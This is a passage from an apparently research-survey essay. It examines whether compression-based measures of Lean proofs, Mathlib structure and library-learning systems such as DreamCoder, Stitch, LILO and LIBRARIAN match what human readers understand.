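| Reduction in words | 8.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

On the Putnam 2025 problems, Proof-Refactor scored higher although it removed fewer words, so the judge's preferences did not simply follow length. On PutnamBench, it scored higher and removed more words.

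These scores should be treated with caution because a language model assigned them. Fu and colleagues compared the model's judgments with those of human reviewers on 28 problems, and the two preferred the same refactoring on 21 (75%), compared with about 14 expected by chance. The reviewers and the model used the same scoring instructions, so their agreement suggests that the model applies the instructions roughly as people do. It doesn't show whether the instructions favor proofs that people understand better. The instructions reward general lemma statements, which Proof-Refactor was built to produce, but the experiments in the previous section found no clear evidence that generality helps readers.

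When Fu and colleagues removed the second language model, the average improvement fell from +0.31 to −0.55. In the same table, the full system won only 39.1% of its comparisons and lost 52.2%, despite its positive average. They say these figures compare the results with the original proofs, but several of the averages are identical to those for the comparison with Claude Code, so it is unclear which comparison the win rate describes.

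The outputs also show that a cleaner structure can leave out the point of a proof. In a Putnam problem from 1971, the task is to show that a polynomial P with P(0) = 0 and P(x² + 1) = P(x)² + 1 must be P(x) = x. The conditions give P(1) = 1, then P(2) = 2, P(5) = 5, P(26) = 26 and so on. P(x) − x therefore has infinitely many roots, so it must be the zero polynomial.

Proof-Refactor moved the supporting facts into four lemmas, each with a one-line description, but left the main proof without comments. Claude Code kept most of the argument in one long proof and added comments, including one that a polynomial of degree d would have at least d + 1 roots. That comment may be the most useful line in either version for a reader who wants to know why the theorem is true.

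## Do structural measures separate human mathematics from machine-written mathematics?

Human-written and machine-written Lean libraries differ on structural measures, but partly for reasons unrelated to readers. Proofs by AI systems state more intermediate claims that don't make the proof shorter, and they contain more repeated steps that have not been made into named lemmas. Some of this difference comes from the automated tactics the systems call, and some probably comes from the libraries' different purposes. The most ambitious theory in this area concerns a broader contrast, between the mathematics that people value and everything else that follows from the axioms.

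### The compression thesis

*Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues that human mathematics is the part of all valid deduction that nested definitions, lemmas and theorems can compress. Human mathematics here means the arguments that people find and those they would appreciate if an AI system found them.

The set of all valid deductions is vastly larger than human mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. Take ten true statements, join every pair with "and", then join every pair of the results, and keep repeating this. Ignoring small factors, the first round gives 100 statements, the second 10,000 and the third 100 million, none of them worth reading.

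Aksenov and colleagues test their idea on Mathlib, which they treat as a sample of human mathematics. They calculate three numbers for each definition, lemma or theorem:

- Wrapped length is the number of tokens in the item as Lean reads its source.
- Unwrapped length is the number of primitives that remain after replacing every reference with what it refers to, all the way down to Lean's core library.
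- Depth is the length of the longest chain of references from the item down to the primitives.

Suppose item X refers to primitives five times, Y refers to X twice and to one primitive, and Z refers to Y twice. Their unwrapped lengths are 5, 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 and 2 × 11 = 22, and their depths are 1, 2 and 3. Wrapped length counts only the tokens the author typed, so a command like `simp` is short by this measure even though Lean turns it into many references.

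The October 2025 version of Mathlib has about 464,000 items. The median wrapped length at each depth stays between roughly 50 and 120 tokens, from the shallowest items to those about 300 levels deep, while unwrapped length roughly doubles with each level. The longest item, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ primitives.

An item at depth 250 is typically not much longer, in wrapped length, than one at depth 20, so authors evidently introduce new names instead of writing longer text. A reader of the deeper item still has to know what those names mean, and none of the three numbers measures that.

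### From Mathlib to the thesis

The argument from these figures to the thesis relies on two models that represent a proof as a string of symbols and a definition as a name for a longer string.

In the first model, the order of the symbols doesn't matter, so a string is just a count of each symbol. Place notation shows how much names can shorten these strings. With names for ten and a hundred, any number up to 999 takes at most 27 symbols (nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones). Adding a name for a thousand extends the range to 9,999 with at most nine more symbols. The range therefore grows exponentially with the number of names, although some numbers still need relatively long strings. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) gives an example with names for 3, 9, 27 and higher powers of three, where 27 takes one symbol but 25 takes five (9 + 9 + 3 + 3 + 1).

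Order matters in the second model, so there are 2ʳ strings of length r over two letters, too many for short expressions to cover if there are few names. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of names of each length grows only polynomially, there is a constant d such that, for every s, some string of length d × s needs more than s symbols. The length at which s symbols are enough for every string therefore grows at most linearly with s.

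They compare each model's predictions for named items with the Mathlib figures and conclude that Mathlib behaves like the first model. They infer that human mathematics grows only polynomially inside a space that grows exponentially.

The nested "and" statements are a problem for this inference. Suppose a library names A ∧ B and C ∧ D, then names the conjunction of those two, and continues upwards. Each entry takes one short line, but its unwrapped length is a little over twice that of the entries one level below. Flat wrapped length and doubling unwrapped length are also the pattern in Mathlib, yet this library is worthless. The pattern is therefore at best necessary for valuable mathematics, not sufficient.

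The same example weakens the case against the second model, since the order of symbols matters in its formulas and its library needs only a few names at each level. Aksenov and colleagues rule out this combination because, with so few names, a named string would almost never contain another. That is true if the names are chosen at random, but authors build each name out of earlier ones.

Exponential growth is also hard to avoid in any library where items build on each other. The dependency graph in *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026) has 308,129 declarations and 8.4 million links, about 27 per declaration. With that many references, one doubling per level is modest and suggests that most references lead to fairly shallow items.

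The first model also predicts that wrapped length is constant, because it treats every named item like a power of ten, and this doesn't fit Mathlib very well. A constant wrapped length couldn't predict unwrapped length, but in Mathlib each extra token of wrapped length goes with an increase of about 0.4 in the base-2 logarithm of unwrapped length. Ten extra tokens therefore go with an unwrapped length about 16 times as long. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that some Mathlib items behave like powers of ten and others like ordinary numbers. This may be right, but they haven't identified which items are which, and they call that a central open problem.

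The other half of the thesis is that most valid deduction resists compression. No library of random theorems exists to test this, so Aksenov and colleagues argue from complexity theory. Their example is the statement that a given Boolean formula is never true. Experts believe the shortest proof is exponentially long for typical formulas. Aksenov and colleagues say radically shorter proofs would contradict P ≠ NP, but the relevant assumption is NP ≠ co-NP, as with the propositional proofs discussed earlier. Nobody has shown that NP = co-NP would imply P = NP. Most experts believe both assumptions, so the conclusion is plausible, but it concerns statements that no mathematician would list one by one.

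Barkeshli and colleagues, one of whom is among the four people who proposed the thesis, allow for a different explanation. They compare the history of mathematics to evolution, in which chance events shaped many features. If the comparison holds, human mathematics is distinctive partly because of which areas people happened to explore.

Aksenov and colleagues hope to use compression to guide AI systems towards interesting mathematics. One of their scores for interest is the wrapped length of a proof divided by that of its statement, so short statements that have long proofs score highly. They point out that this score can be gamed. For example, if k is an enormous number with a short description, the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols is short, but any proof of it must be at least roughly the square root of k symbols long. The theorem scores extremely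 highly, though few people would find it that interesting. Their proposed refinement also rewards items that other high-scoring items depend on. They haven't yet compared any of these scores with human judgements of interest.

### Measuring claims inside proofs

There is much better data on the narrower question of whether machine-written proofs differ from human ones. Aryal took a random sample of the 524 projects in OpenAI's public library of AI-written mathematics and measured 96 of them, using the same version of Mathlib that OpenAI used. Three smaller AI-written collections came from other systems: a formalisation of sphere packing, solutions to the 2025 Putnam competition, and solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

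Because Mathlib is unusually polished, Aryal also added a second human group of two research projects, one on Carleson's theorem about Fourier series and one on turning a sphere inside out. Like many of the AI-written projects, each aims at a particular result.

The measurements use proof terms and start from Aryal's inequality for when a claim saves space, which comes from counting nodes. Suppose the proof of a claim has p nodes and the main proof uses the claim u times. Without the claim, the term contains u copies of its proof, or u × p nodes. With the claim, it contains one copy, u references of one node each, and one node that introduces the name, or p + u + 1. The claim saves space if

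u × p > p + u + 1, which is the same as (u − 1) × p > u + 1.

A claim with a single use always adds two nodes.

Consider a proof with 20 nodes of its own. It has two 10-node claims, one used five times and the other once. It also contains an 8-node argument that the author wrote out three times without naming it.

| Version of the proof | Nodes |
|---|---|
| No named claims | 20 + 50 + 10 + 24 = 104 |
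| As written | 20 + 16 + 12 + 24 = 72 |
| Only the author's claims that save space | 20 + 16 + 10 + 24 = 70 |
| The same, with the repeated argument named | 20 + 16 + 10 + 12 = 58 |

Aryal compares such sizes in bits, where one bit is a factor of two. Compressibility is the most the author's claims could save, here log₂(104/70) ≈ 0.57. Redundancy is how much larger the written proof is than that best version, here log₂(72/70) ≈ 0.04. The realised share is the compressibility divided by the saving available when a program may also name repeated arguments that the author missed. That saving is log₂(104/58) ≈ 0.84, so the realised share is about 68%. For a whole collection, Aryal sums the compressibility and the available saving separately over all proofs before dividing.

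The table covers proofs with at least ten steps. The bits are averages per proof.

| | Mathlib | Human research | OpenAI | Sphere packing | Putnam | IMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 143,448 | 3,195 | 25,928 | 3,553 | 353 | 29 |
| Proofs with a claim | 17% | 33% | 47% | 54% | 73% | 69% |
| Compressibility | 0.029 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Redundancy | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.071 | 0.188 | 0.174 | 0.159 |
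| Share of proofs that their own claims lengthen | 13% | 26% | 40% | 50% | 67% | 55% |
| Realised share | 73% | 61% | 31% | 14% | 30% | 33% |

Redundancy separates the groups well. A random OpenAI project is more redundant than a random Mathlib project 95% of the time, and more redundant than a human research project 85% of the time. But the effect is small in absolute terms, with OpenAI's proofs on average about 5% larger than the best arrangement of their own claims, compared with about 1% for Mathlib's.

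OpenAI's realised share is lower than Mathlib's, even though its claims could save slightly more per proof (0.035 bits against 0.029). The share is lower because OpenAI's proofs contain about three times as much repetition worth naming (0.115 bits against 0.039). Much of that repetition comes from automated tactics such as `omega`, a procedure for integer arithmetic, which write long certificates whose steps authors cannot name into the proof term.

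OpenAI's proofs call automation in 21% of cases, against 4% for Mathlib. Among proofs that call none, the realised share is 55% for OpenAI, 82% for the human research projects and 86% for Mathlib, and the two human groups are statistically indistinguishable. This is the best evidence that the difference between OpenAI's proofs and the human ones isn't due only to polish or tools.

Aryal's method finds repeated arguments only when they are identical. It doesn't count a lemma that covers several different cases, like those in the doubling example, although mathematicians value this kind of lemma most.

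### Why state a claim that saves nothing?

In Mathlib, 74% of intermediate claims are used once, 25% are used several times and 1% are never used. Deleting every claim that doesn't save space would remove at least three-quarters of the intermediate claims and shorten Mathlib's proofs by about 1% on average.

People must therefore write most of these claims for reasons other than length. Their survival in Mathlib is strong evidence for this, because its reviewers shorten proofs before accepting them. According to Aryal, people write these claims to organise a proof, which makes them signposts like the step `product` in the parity example.

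Some intermediate claims in a Lean proof may serve Lean more than the reader. An author may state an inequality just so that `linarith` can use it, or restate a fact in the form that the next lemma requires. The statistics can't distinguish these claims from claims meant to guide the reader.

They also can't distinguish claims that guide the reader from clutter. The proportion of single-use claims is even higher in the AI-written collections, at 82% for OpenAI and 86% to 88% for the others. Such claims don't always help the reader, or these proofs would be the easiest to follow. Almost all of the redundancy that Aryal found in OpenAI's proofs comes from single-use claims, so a measure of machine waste mostly counts something that people also do on purpose.

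Saving space doesn't seem to be the main purpose even of claims that a proof uses several times. Some of these claims are implications, which are more like general lemmas than single facts. Aryal found that Mathlib proofs with such claims contain less repetition (0.50 to 0.59 bits) than proofs whose shared claims are simple facts (0.74 bits), and suggests that the purpose of the implications is abstraction. This is some evidence against the idea that compression explains what people value, at least within single proofs. The enormous unwrapped lengths in Mathlib come from definitions and lemmas that build on each other across the library.

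### Confounds and results that changed

Aryal lists five reasons a comparison with Mathlib can mislead. Mathlib has a house style. It is a general-purpose library, whereas most of the other projects aim at particular results. It is tied to a version of Lean, so older proofs may fail to compile. Proof terms reflect the author's tools as well as their choices. Finally, the collections cover different subjects.

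The version problem was severe for the smaller collections. Sphere packing lost 20% of its theorems, the Putnam solutions 11% and the IMO solutions 67%. Even the human-written Carleson project lost 222 of 4,898. Longer proofs were more likely to fail, so the surviving samples are biased towards shorter proofs.

One natural measure of description length mainly reflects how closely code follows Mathlib's conventions. Aryal trained a simple language model on Mathlib's source code and calculated how many bits per token it needed to encode other code. It needed 7.00 bits for OpenAI's code and 5.15 for held-out Mathlib code, and 76% of that gap came from the names of lemmas, hypotheses and definitions. Human research code took 6.67 bits, except for the parts written to be added to Mathlib later, which took 5.15.

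Another comparison counts how often each type of step occurs in a proof term. OpenAI's mix of steps was 5.8 times as far from Mathlib's as random samples of Mathlib were from the rest of the library. Treating each call to automation as one step reduced this to 3.7. For human research code, it reduced the figure from 1.8 to 1.1, which is within the normal variation. Automation therefore explains most of the difference between the human research projects and Mathlib, but only about a third of the difference for OpenAI's proofs. This comparison doesn't control for subject.

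Several first impressions didn't survive further checks:

- OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's, but mostly because they call more automation.
- They seemed slightly more compressible, but the difference disappeared in proofs without automation.
- With 67 projects, OpenAI seemed to save more than Mathlib by splitting projects into lemmas. With 94, the difference was no longer significant.
- OpenAI's steps seemed as predictable as Mathlib's, but only because its redundant claims are very predictable. In proofs without redundancy, its steps were harder to predict.

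Aryal also checked the software against theorems about cut elimination. One of these checks initially failed for more than half of the Mathlib proofs it applied to, which exposed two errors in the program. Reporting these problems makes the remaining results more credible, but the problems also show how easily such figures can change.

### The Lean Census

In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) compare whole libraries instead of individual proofs. They count a library as human-written if people review every contribution, even if AI tools drafted some of it, and as AI-generated if it gets little or no line-by-line review. Of their six libraries, CSLib (computer science) and PhysLib (physics) are human-written, and the other four are AI-generated. They compare all six with Mathlib and with its Archive and Counterexamples, a set of one-off proofs that Mathlib's community writes and reviews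 outside the main library.

In the table, an instance is a declaration that tells Lean that an object has a certain structure. For example, an instance can tell Lean that the integers form a ring, so that general results about rings apply to them automatically. Only the file that contains a private declaration can use it.

| Library | Written by | Claims per theorem | Text in declarations used once | Instances | Private |
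|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | people | 0.21 | 31% | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| Mathlib's one-off proofs | people | 0.89 | not reported | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| CSLib | people | 0.31 | 36% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | people | 0.64 | 43% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 2.7% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 3.2% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 0.8% | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 1.2% | 37.1% |

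The AI-generated libraries have more claims per theorem than the three human-written libraries, and their median proofs are longer (22 to 49 tokens, compared with 10 to 17). But Mathlib's one-off proofs have as many claims per theorem as Tau Ceti, which suggests that people also write long proofs full of claims when they don't expect anyone to build on them. The one-off proofs resemble other human work in their figures for instances and private declarations, so purpose doesn't explain the differences on those measures.

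Those two figures concern reuse by other code. A missing instance or a private lemma makes a library harder to build on, but someone reading a proof from top to bottom may not notice either. Libraries differ more clearly on these figures than on any measure that bears directly on comprehension.

Asher and Pellegrino take a high number of claims as a sign that the author should have turned some of them into lemmas. Under Aryal's redundancy measure, the same claims count as waste if they are used only once, while Lamport would want more of them. These interpretations lead to different edits, and we could choose between them only by testing the edits on readers.

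The census also included a variant of the thesis's main quantity, unwrapped length per token. On a logarithmic scale, the median is 73 bits for Mathlib, 42 for CSLib and 201 for PhysLib, and the medians for the AI-generated libraries range from 74 to 166. The measure varies as much among Mathlib's subject areas (16 to 229) as among the libraries, so it doesn't separate human from machine work. This doesn't refute Aksenov and colleagues, because AI systems that formalise textbooks are still writing human mathematics in their sense. AI-generated libraries also build on Mathlib, so a one-line definition can inherit a very large unwrapped length from the Mathlib items it cites. Still, a high compression score is not evidence that a person wrote or organised the text.

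Asher and Pellegrino computed several dozen statistics and reported the ones that best illustrated the differences, which makes the separation look cleaner than an arbitrary selection would. Mathlib's own areas differ by a factor of 17 in claims per theorem, and the libraries cover different subjects.

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) avoids that last problem by comparing informal proofs of the same theorems by AI systems and people. Language models reproved all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, citing only results available within Euclid's system. The sets of results that different AI runs cited were nearly twice as similar to each other as to those cited in human proofs, and this gap was more likely for propositions with more complex proofs. Asher and Pellegrino report that the models cited definitions and postulates far more often than the human proofs did.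 A style that relies less on earlier propositions may be harder to follow because its proofs have to re-derive them, or easier because the reader needs to know less.

Asher and Pellegrino suggest a check on their statistics. When a project moves material into Mathlib, its figures should move towards Mathlib's, and merging lemmas back into the proofs of a Mathlib area should have the opposite effect. They haven't done this check, and they leave open whether the statistics match what reviewers and maintainers mean by quality. This could be tested by having reviewers judge files without knowing who wrote them. The test would still measure opinions, though, and reviewers who know Mathlib well may value short proofs that a newcomer can't follow.

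## Does compressing code produce abstractions that people understand?

Compressing code produces some functions that people recognise, such as one that draws a polygon, and others that are hard to name. Library learning compresses a body of programs by finding functions they can reuse. Its developers have mostly measured how much these functions shorten code and help a computer solve new problems. They have collected much less evidence on how well people understand the functions.

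### When a function pays for itself

Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, illustrate the idea with three small programs. In ordinary notation, they calculate:

1. 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
2. 3 + 4 × (3 + x), for every x in a list
3. 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))

All three programs add 3 to a product, so we can define f(a, b) = 3 + a × b and rewrite them as f(2 + 4, 2), f(4, 3 + x) for every x in the list, and 2 × f(x, 2 + 1).

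To see whether this is worthwhile, count each number, variable, operation and function name as one symbol and ignore the punctuation. The body of f has five symbols and a call such as f(a, b) has three, so each use saves two. The definition costs five. The total saving is

uses × (body − call) − definition = 3 × (5 − 3) − 5 = 1.

| Function | Body | Call | Definition | Uses | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
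| f(a, b) = 3 + a × b | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| The same | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The same | 5 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| g(a) = 3 + a | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| s(a) = a × a, for (x + 1) × (x + 1) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The last row shows another way an abstraction can shorten a program. Each call to s contains x + 1 once instead of twice, so defining s shortens the program after fewer calls than defining f does.

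Bowers and colleagues give f as the best function for their three programs. By this count, though, g does equally well, because the programs add 3 to something in four places. Each function saves one symbol whatever the 3 means, but a programmer would want to know what it means before choosing between them. If it is a delivery charge, f gives the cost of an order, and anyone who changes the charge has to edit only one line. If the 3s are unrelated, f makes separate calculations depend on the same code, and changing one of them means taking f apart again.

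### DreamCoder

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that alternates between solving problems and compressing its solutions. It starts with some basic operations and a set of problems, each of which might be a few input lists with the correct outputs. A neural network predicts which operations are likely to help, and the system tries programs in order of probability until some of them work. It then looks for new functions that shorten these programs and adds them to its library. Finally, it trains the network on the problems it has solved and on problems made from random programs that use the new library.

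The compression step minimises the two-part description length, which is the length of the library plus the length of the solutions rewritten using the library.

DreamCoder can find shared structure that isn't visible in the original programs. In one example, it has written one program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. Both work through the list one item at a time, but x + x and x − 1 are in the middle of the code. DreamCoder rewrites each program so that the part that differs becomes a separate function. The remaining shared code is `map`, a standard tool in functional programming that applies a given function to every item in a list.

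There are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs in this example. DreamCoder can search them because it stores each shared part only once, in a structure with about a million nodes.

Many of the functions it found are ones that people already use. On list problems, it learned to filter a list, then to find the largest item, then the nth largest, and then to sort, with each function using the one before. The sorting program reads as "get the nth largest number, for n = 1, 2, 3, ..." and has five function calls, compared with 32 when written in the starting operations. On drawing problems, the system learned routines for polygons, circles and spirals. From numerical data on 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, it learned vector operations and then a general inverse-square law, which covers both gravity and electrostatic force.

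When Ellis and colleagues gave the system only a few basic operations from the programming language Lisp, it learned a general counting function. With a start of 0 and a step of +1, this function produces the list 0, 1, 2 and so on. But the library also contains a function that takes another function f and a number n, and lists the numbers from f(n) down to n + 1. If f doubles its input and n is 3, the result is 6, 5, 4. This second function is short because it builds on the counting function, but it is hard to say what it is for.

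Ellis and colleagues call DreamCoder's libraries interpretable, based on their own inspection. They measured how useful the libraries were to the system itself. The deeper a library's chain of functions, the more problems the system tended to solve, with a correlation of 0.79. A deep library makes programs short enough for a search to find, but the reader has to learn every layer before the top one makes sense. In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) point out that reading a DreamCoder library can require knowing both the subject and lambda calculus, the notation the system writes its functions in.

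### Stitch

DreamCoder's method is slow because it searches through so many rewrites. Stitch, a program by Bowers and colleagues, builds a function directly, from the outside in, leaving holes for the parts it hasn't filled in yet.

In the arithmetic example, the unfinished function "3 + ?" matches four places. Filling the hole with a × b leaves three of them, and filling it with something more specific leaves fewer. Filling a hole never adds a match. A function can save at most all the symbols at each place it matches, and the four places have 7, 7, 3 and 7 symbols. So no function that starts with "3 +" can save more than 24 symbols. If Stitch had already found a function that saved 30, it could discard "3 + ?" and every way of completing it.

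This pruning made Stitch between 1,000 and 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder at compressing the same programs, and Stitch usually compressed them at least as well. Bowers and colleagues also ran Stitch on sets of 250 longer programs that DreamCoder couldn't handle. Each time, they had it learn up to ten functions from 80% of the programs and measured how much these functions shortened the other 20%.

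| Programs | Compression of the programs it learned from | Compression of unseen programs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings of nuts and bolts | 12.0 times | 11.6 times | 0.2 seconds |
| Drawings of furniture | 5.0 times | 4.9 times | 2.8 seconds |
| Plans for building castles from blocks | 2.6 times | 2.6 times | 77 seconds |

The results for unseen programs show that the functions aren't tailored to one sample, unlike the lemma that moved three steps at a time because its theorem ended at 9. In the nuts and bolts drawings, the functions also correspond to visible parts, such as a ring of six circles. But the people who created these programs deliberately built them from a hierarchy of parts, and compression recovered that structure. The results are therefore weaker evidence about code that grew without a plan.

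Stitch compares the form of programs, not their meaning. It can't detect that 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 both double a number, because the 2 is in a different position. Running one round of DreamCoder's rewriting first helps with this. On a set of list programs, the combination found the same five standard functions that DreamCoder does, including `map` and `filter`, in less than 2% of the time.

### Why the functions needed names

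Stitch gives its functions labels such as `fn_42`. Grand and colleagues built LILO, which combines Stitch with a language model that writes the programs. They expected the model to do better with a library of ready-made functions, but in early experiments it did worse.

They suspected that the labels were the problem. Rewriting a program in terms of `fn_42` and `fn_43` makes it shorter but hides what it does, much like deliberately obscuring code. So they added a step in which another language model sees examples of each function in use and writes a name and a short description. One function, for instance, matched a, e, i, o or u:

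```
(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))
```

The model names the functions in order, so later names can build on earlier ones. It named one function `vowel_regex`. A consonant is then "not `vowel_regex`", and another function replaces consonants.

The table shows the average percentage of test problems solved over three runs. "Search" means that the system also tried programs systematically, as DreamCoder does.

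| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| With unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| With named and described functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Search, with named and described functions (the full LILO) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Names recovered less than half of the loss on text editing and none of it on drawing. Without search, the model did best with no library. The full system had the highest averages, but its lead over search without a library was tiny except on drawing. The gain on drawing is uncertain because the full system's results there varied so much between runs, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

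Grand and colleagues also tested the finished libraries with a search program that uses no language, and the unnamed functions helped it. With them, it solved 51% of the text-editing problems, compared with 22% with only the starting operations. For drawing, the figures were 31% and 1%. A search program benefits from any function that shortens the answer, without using its meaning, whereas the language model had to infer that meaning from the text, as a person would.

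Description length doesn't reflect this problem, because `fn_42` and `vowel_regex` each count as one symbol. A language model is not a human reader, but people would probably struggle with the unnamed version too.

Adding the names also introduced errors. The model gave two polygon functions names that describe their loops instead of the shapes they draw. It also wrote that a length doubles in one drawing function, when the length stays the same. Running the code checks the function but not its description, so a wrong description can mislead a reader without causing any program to fail. Prose explanations of formal proofs have the same weakness.

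### Libraries that programs don't reuse

Later systems often skipped the compression step and asked a language model to write reusable functions or lemmas directly. Two of them reported better results on mathematics problems. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether reuse was the reason in *Library Learning Doesn't*.

LEGO-Prover writes proofs in Isabelle and stores lemmas for later problems. Across four sets of competition problems, it accumulated more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them, about 6%, appeared in the prompts that led to its final proofs. One lemma occurred word for word in two solutions, and none in three. If a lemma counts as reused whenever its name recurs, the total rises to six.

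TroVE writes Python functions to solve word problems. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it, it produced 15 functions. Across 3,201 questions, two of them were reused in correct answers, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then prevented each system from sharing functions between problems. LEGO-Prover solved only one problem fewer, in a small test with 12 problems and two runs. TroVE's scores rose in three of the four subjects, and two of the increases were statistically significant. They think the original gains came from giving the model more chances to correct itself, or from taking a majority vote over many attempts.

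The problems may be part of the explanation. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE are too varied for new functions to help, because Python's standard libraries already cover what the questions have in common. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), a closer study of LEGO-Prover, calls for researchers to examine what such systems do and to compare them with equal computing budgets.

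The savings formula nearly always gives a negative value for a function that is used only once. Such a function can still help a reader, as most of Mathlib's single-use claims probably do. But a collection of 20,000 lemmas that are rarely reused is a poor guide to a subject, because a reader can't tell which ones matter.

Counting reuse within a library can also mislead. Asher and Pellegrino found that, of the Lean libraries they compared, Mathlib has the largest share of declarations that nothing else in the library uses. Mathlib is a reference work, and many of its results are meant for use outside the library. In Atlas and CSLib Frontier, two of the AI-generated libraries, most of the declarations used exactly once belong to chains in which each lemma serves only the next. These chains divide a proof into steps without producing parts that another proof could use.

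### Code that looks like human code

Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) returned to compression in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, but measured length differently. They argue that counting tokens favours unnatural code, and give the example of Perl golf, a game in which programmers try to write the shortest possible Perl program. The winning entries are notoriously hard to read.

Their system, LIBRARIAN, instead minimises

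−log p(library) − the sum of log p(program given the library),

where p is the probability that a language model assigns to the text. If any program passes fewer of its tests than before, the score is infinite, which rules out that rewrite.

With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. If the language model assigns probability 1/4 to the variable name `total` and 1/1,024 to `q7`, the names add 2 and 10 bits to the score, though each may be a single token. Because the model learned from code that people wrote, the measure favours similar code. In Kumar and Garrabrant's terms, the measure contains a model of what people do, so their argument for leaving people out applies less well to it than to a token count.

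Kovačič and colleagues tested LIBRARIAN on ten groups of 30 solutions to programming-contest problems. A language model took three related programs at a time and proposed eight joint rewrites, each with any new shared functions it needed. The system kept the valid rewrite with the lowest score. Description length fell by 47% and the number of tokens by 34%. The share of tests passed rose by about 6 percentage points, to 91%.

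Each library had about ten functions. On average, each function was used by five programs, but 38% of the functions were used only once. LIBRARIAN scores whole rewrites, so it can keep a function that adds more length than it saves if the rest of the rewrite is good enough.

Coding agents did much worse when asked to create a shared library for several larger projects. When Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both planned and carried out the work, the description length of the small projects rose to between 2.5 and 9.1 times the original. In one recurring failure, the agent wrote a library, imported it, and then rewrote the same functions instead of calling them. These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

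### Preference and understanding

Kovačič and colleagues compared description length, token count and cyclomatic complexity as targets to minimise. Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, counts the separate paths through a program. A program with no branches or loops scores 1, and each simple branch or loop adds 1. Minimising description length also reduced the other two measures, but minimising either of those didn't reliably reduce description length.

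In a small study, four human judges compared two rewrites of the same three programs for each of 19 problems and chose the better one. Both rewrites passed all the tests. Description length agreed best with the judges' choices, and token count was also a reasonable guide.

This is some evidence that the measure captures what programmers like, but there are reasons for caution. The four judges were authors of the paper, although they didn't know the rewrites' scores. They were told to give the most weight to whether the functions were reusable, which compression also rewards, and to ignore comments, which often matter to a reader. The pairs included the rewrites with the best and worst description lengths, which makes agreement easier than it would be for two similar versions. Above all, the judges said which version they preferred and did not have to show that they understood it.

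An example shows how preference for short code and understanding can separate. Both of these Python functions test whether a positive whole number is a power of two:

```python
def short(n):
    return n & (n - 1) == 0

def plain(n):
    while n % 2 == 0:
        n = n // 2
    return n == 1
```

The short version of the power-of-two test has fewer tokens than the plain version and a cyclomatic complexity of 1 instead of 2. But to understand it, someone who has never seen the trick has to know that `&` compares binary digits, and that subtracting 1 from a power of two turns its single 1 into a 0 and the zeros after it into 1s. The plain version keeps halving the number while it is even, then checks whether 1 is left. An experienced programmer may prefer the short version, and a language model might also give it a high probability because the trick is well known. A beginner would probably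 understand only the plain version.

A good function name removes most of this difficulty. If the function is called `is_power_of_two`, most readers never need to look inside it. Asher and Pellegrino connect this idea to David Parnas, who argued that each part of a program should hide one design decision behind a small interface. Mathlib, for example, constructs the real numbers from sequences of fractions, but outside a few files its proofs use only general properties such as completeness, so readers can work with the real numbers without knowing the construction.

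In compression, a function's value depends on the length of the text it replaces and how often it replaces it, not on whether it lets a reader ignore what is inside. The delivery-charge function and the accidental match of three unrelated 3s save the same number of symbols, but only the delivery-charge function gives the reader one idea in place of several.

Testing whether people understand the functions would require asking programmers to use them, for instance by predicting what a call returns from the function's name and description alone. According to Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, TroVE's developers measured how easily people could verify its solutions, but most evaluations of library learning have relied on the number of problems solved. Software engineering researchers, including Buse and Weimer, and Scalabrino and colleagues, have studied more broadly how measures of code relate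 to programmers' judgements and understanding.

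## Is the shortest formula that fits the data the easiest to interpret?

The shortest formula that fits the data is often easier to read than a long one, but it can also be a chain of nested functions that a scientist cannot interpret. Symbolic regression searches for formulas that fit data. Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form, such as a straight line, and calculates the constants, while symbolic regression has to find the form as well.

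*(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025) describes the most common method of searching for formulas that fit data, which works by analogy with natural selection. A program generates random formulas and discards those that fit badly. It then makes new ones by changing part of a formula or swapping parts between two formulas, and repeats the process. Accuracy alone can't identify the best formula, because a polynomial of degree N − 1 can pass exactly through any N data points. So the program also measures complexity, and keeps the most accurate formula it has found at each level of complexity. These formulas form a trade-off curve between accuracy and complexity, known as the Pareto front.

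### Picking a formula from the curve

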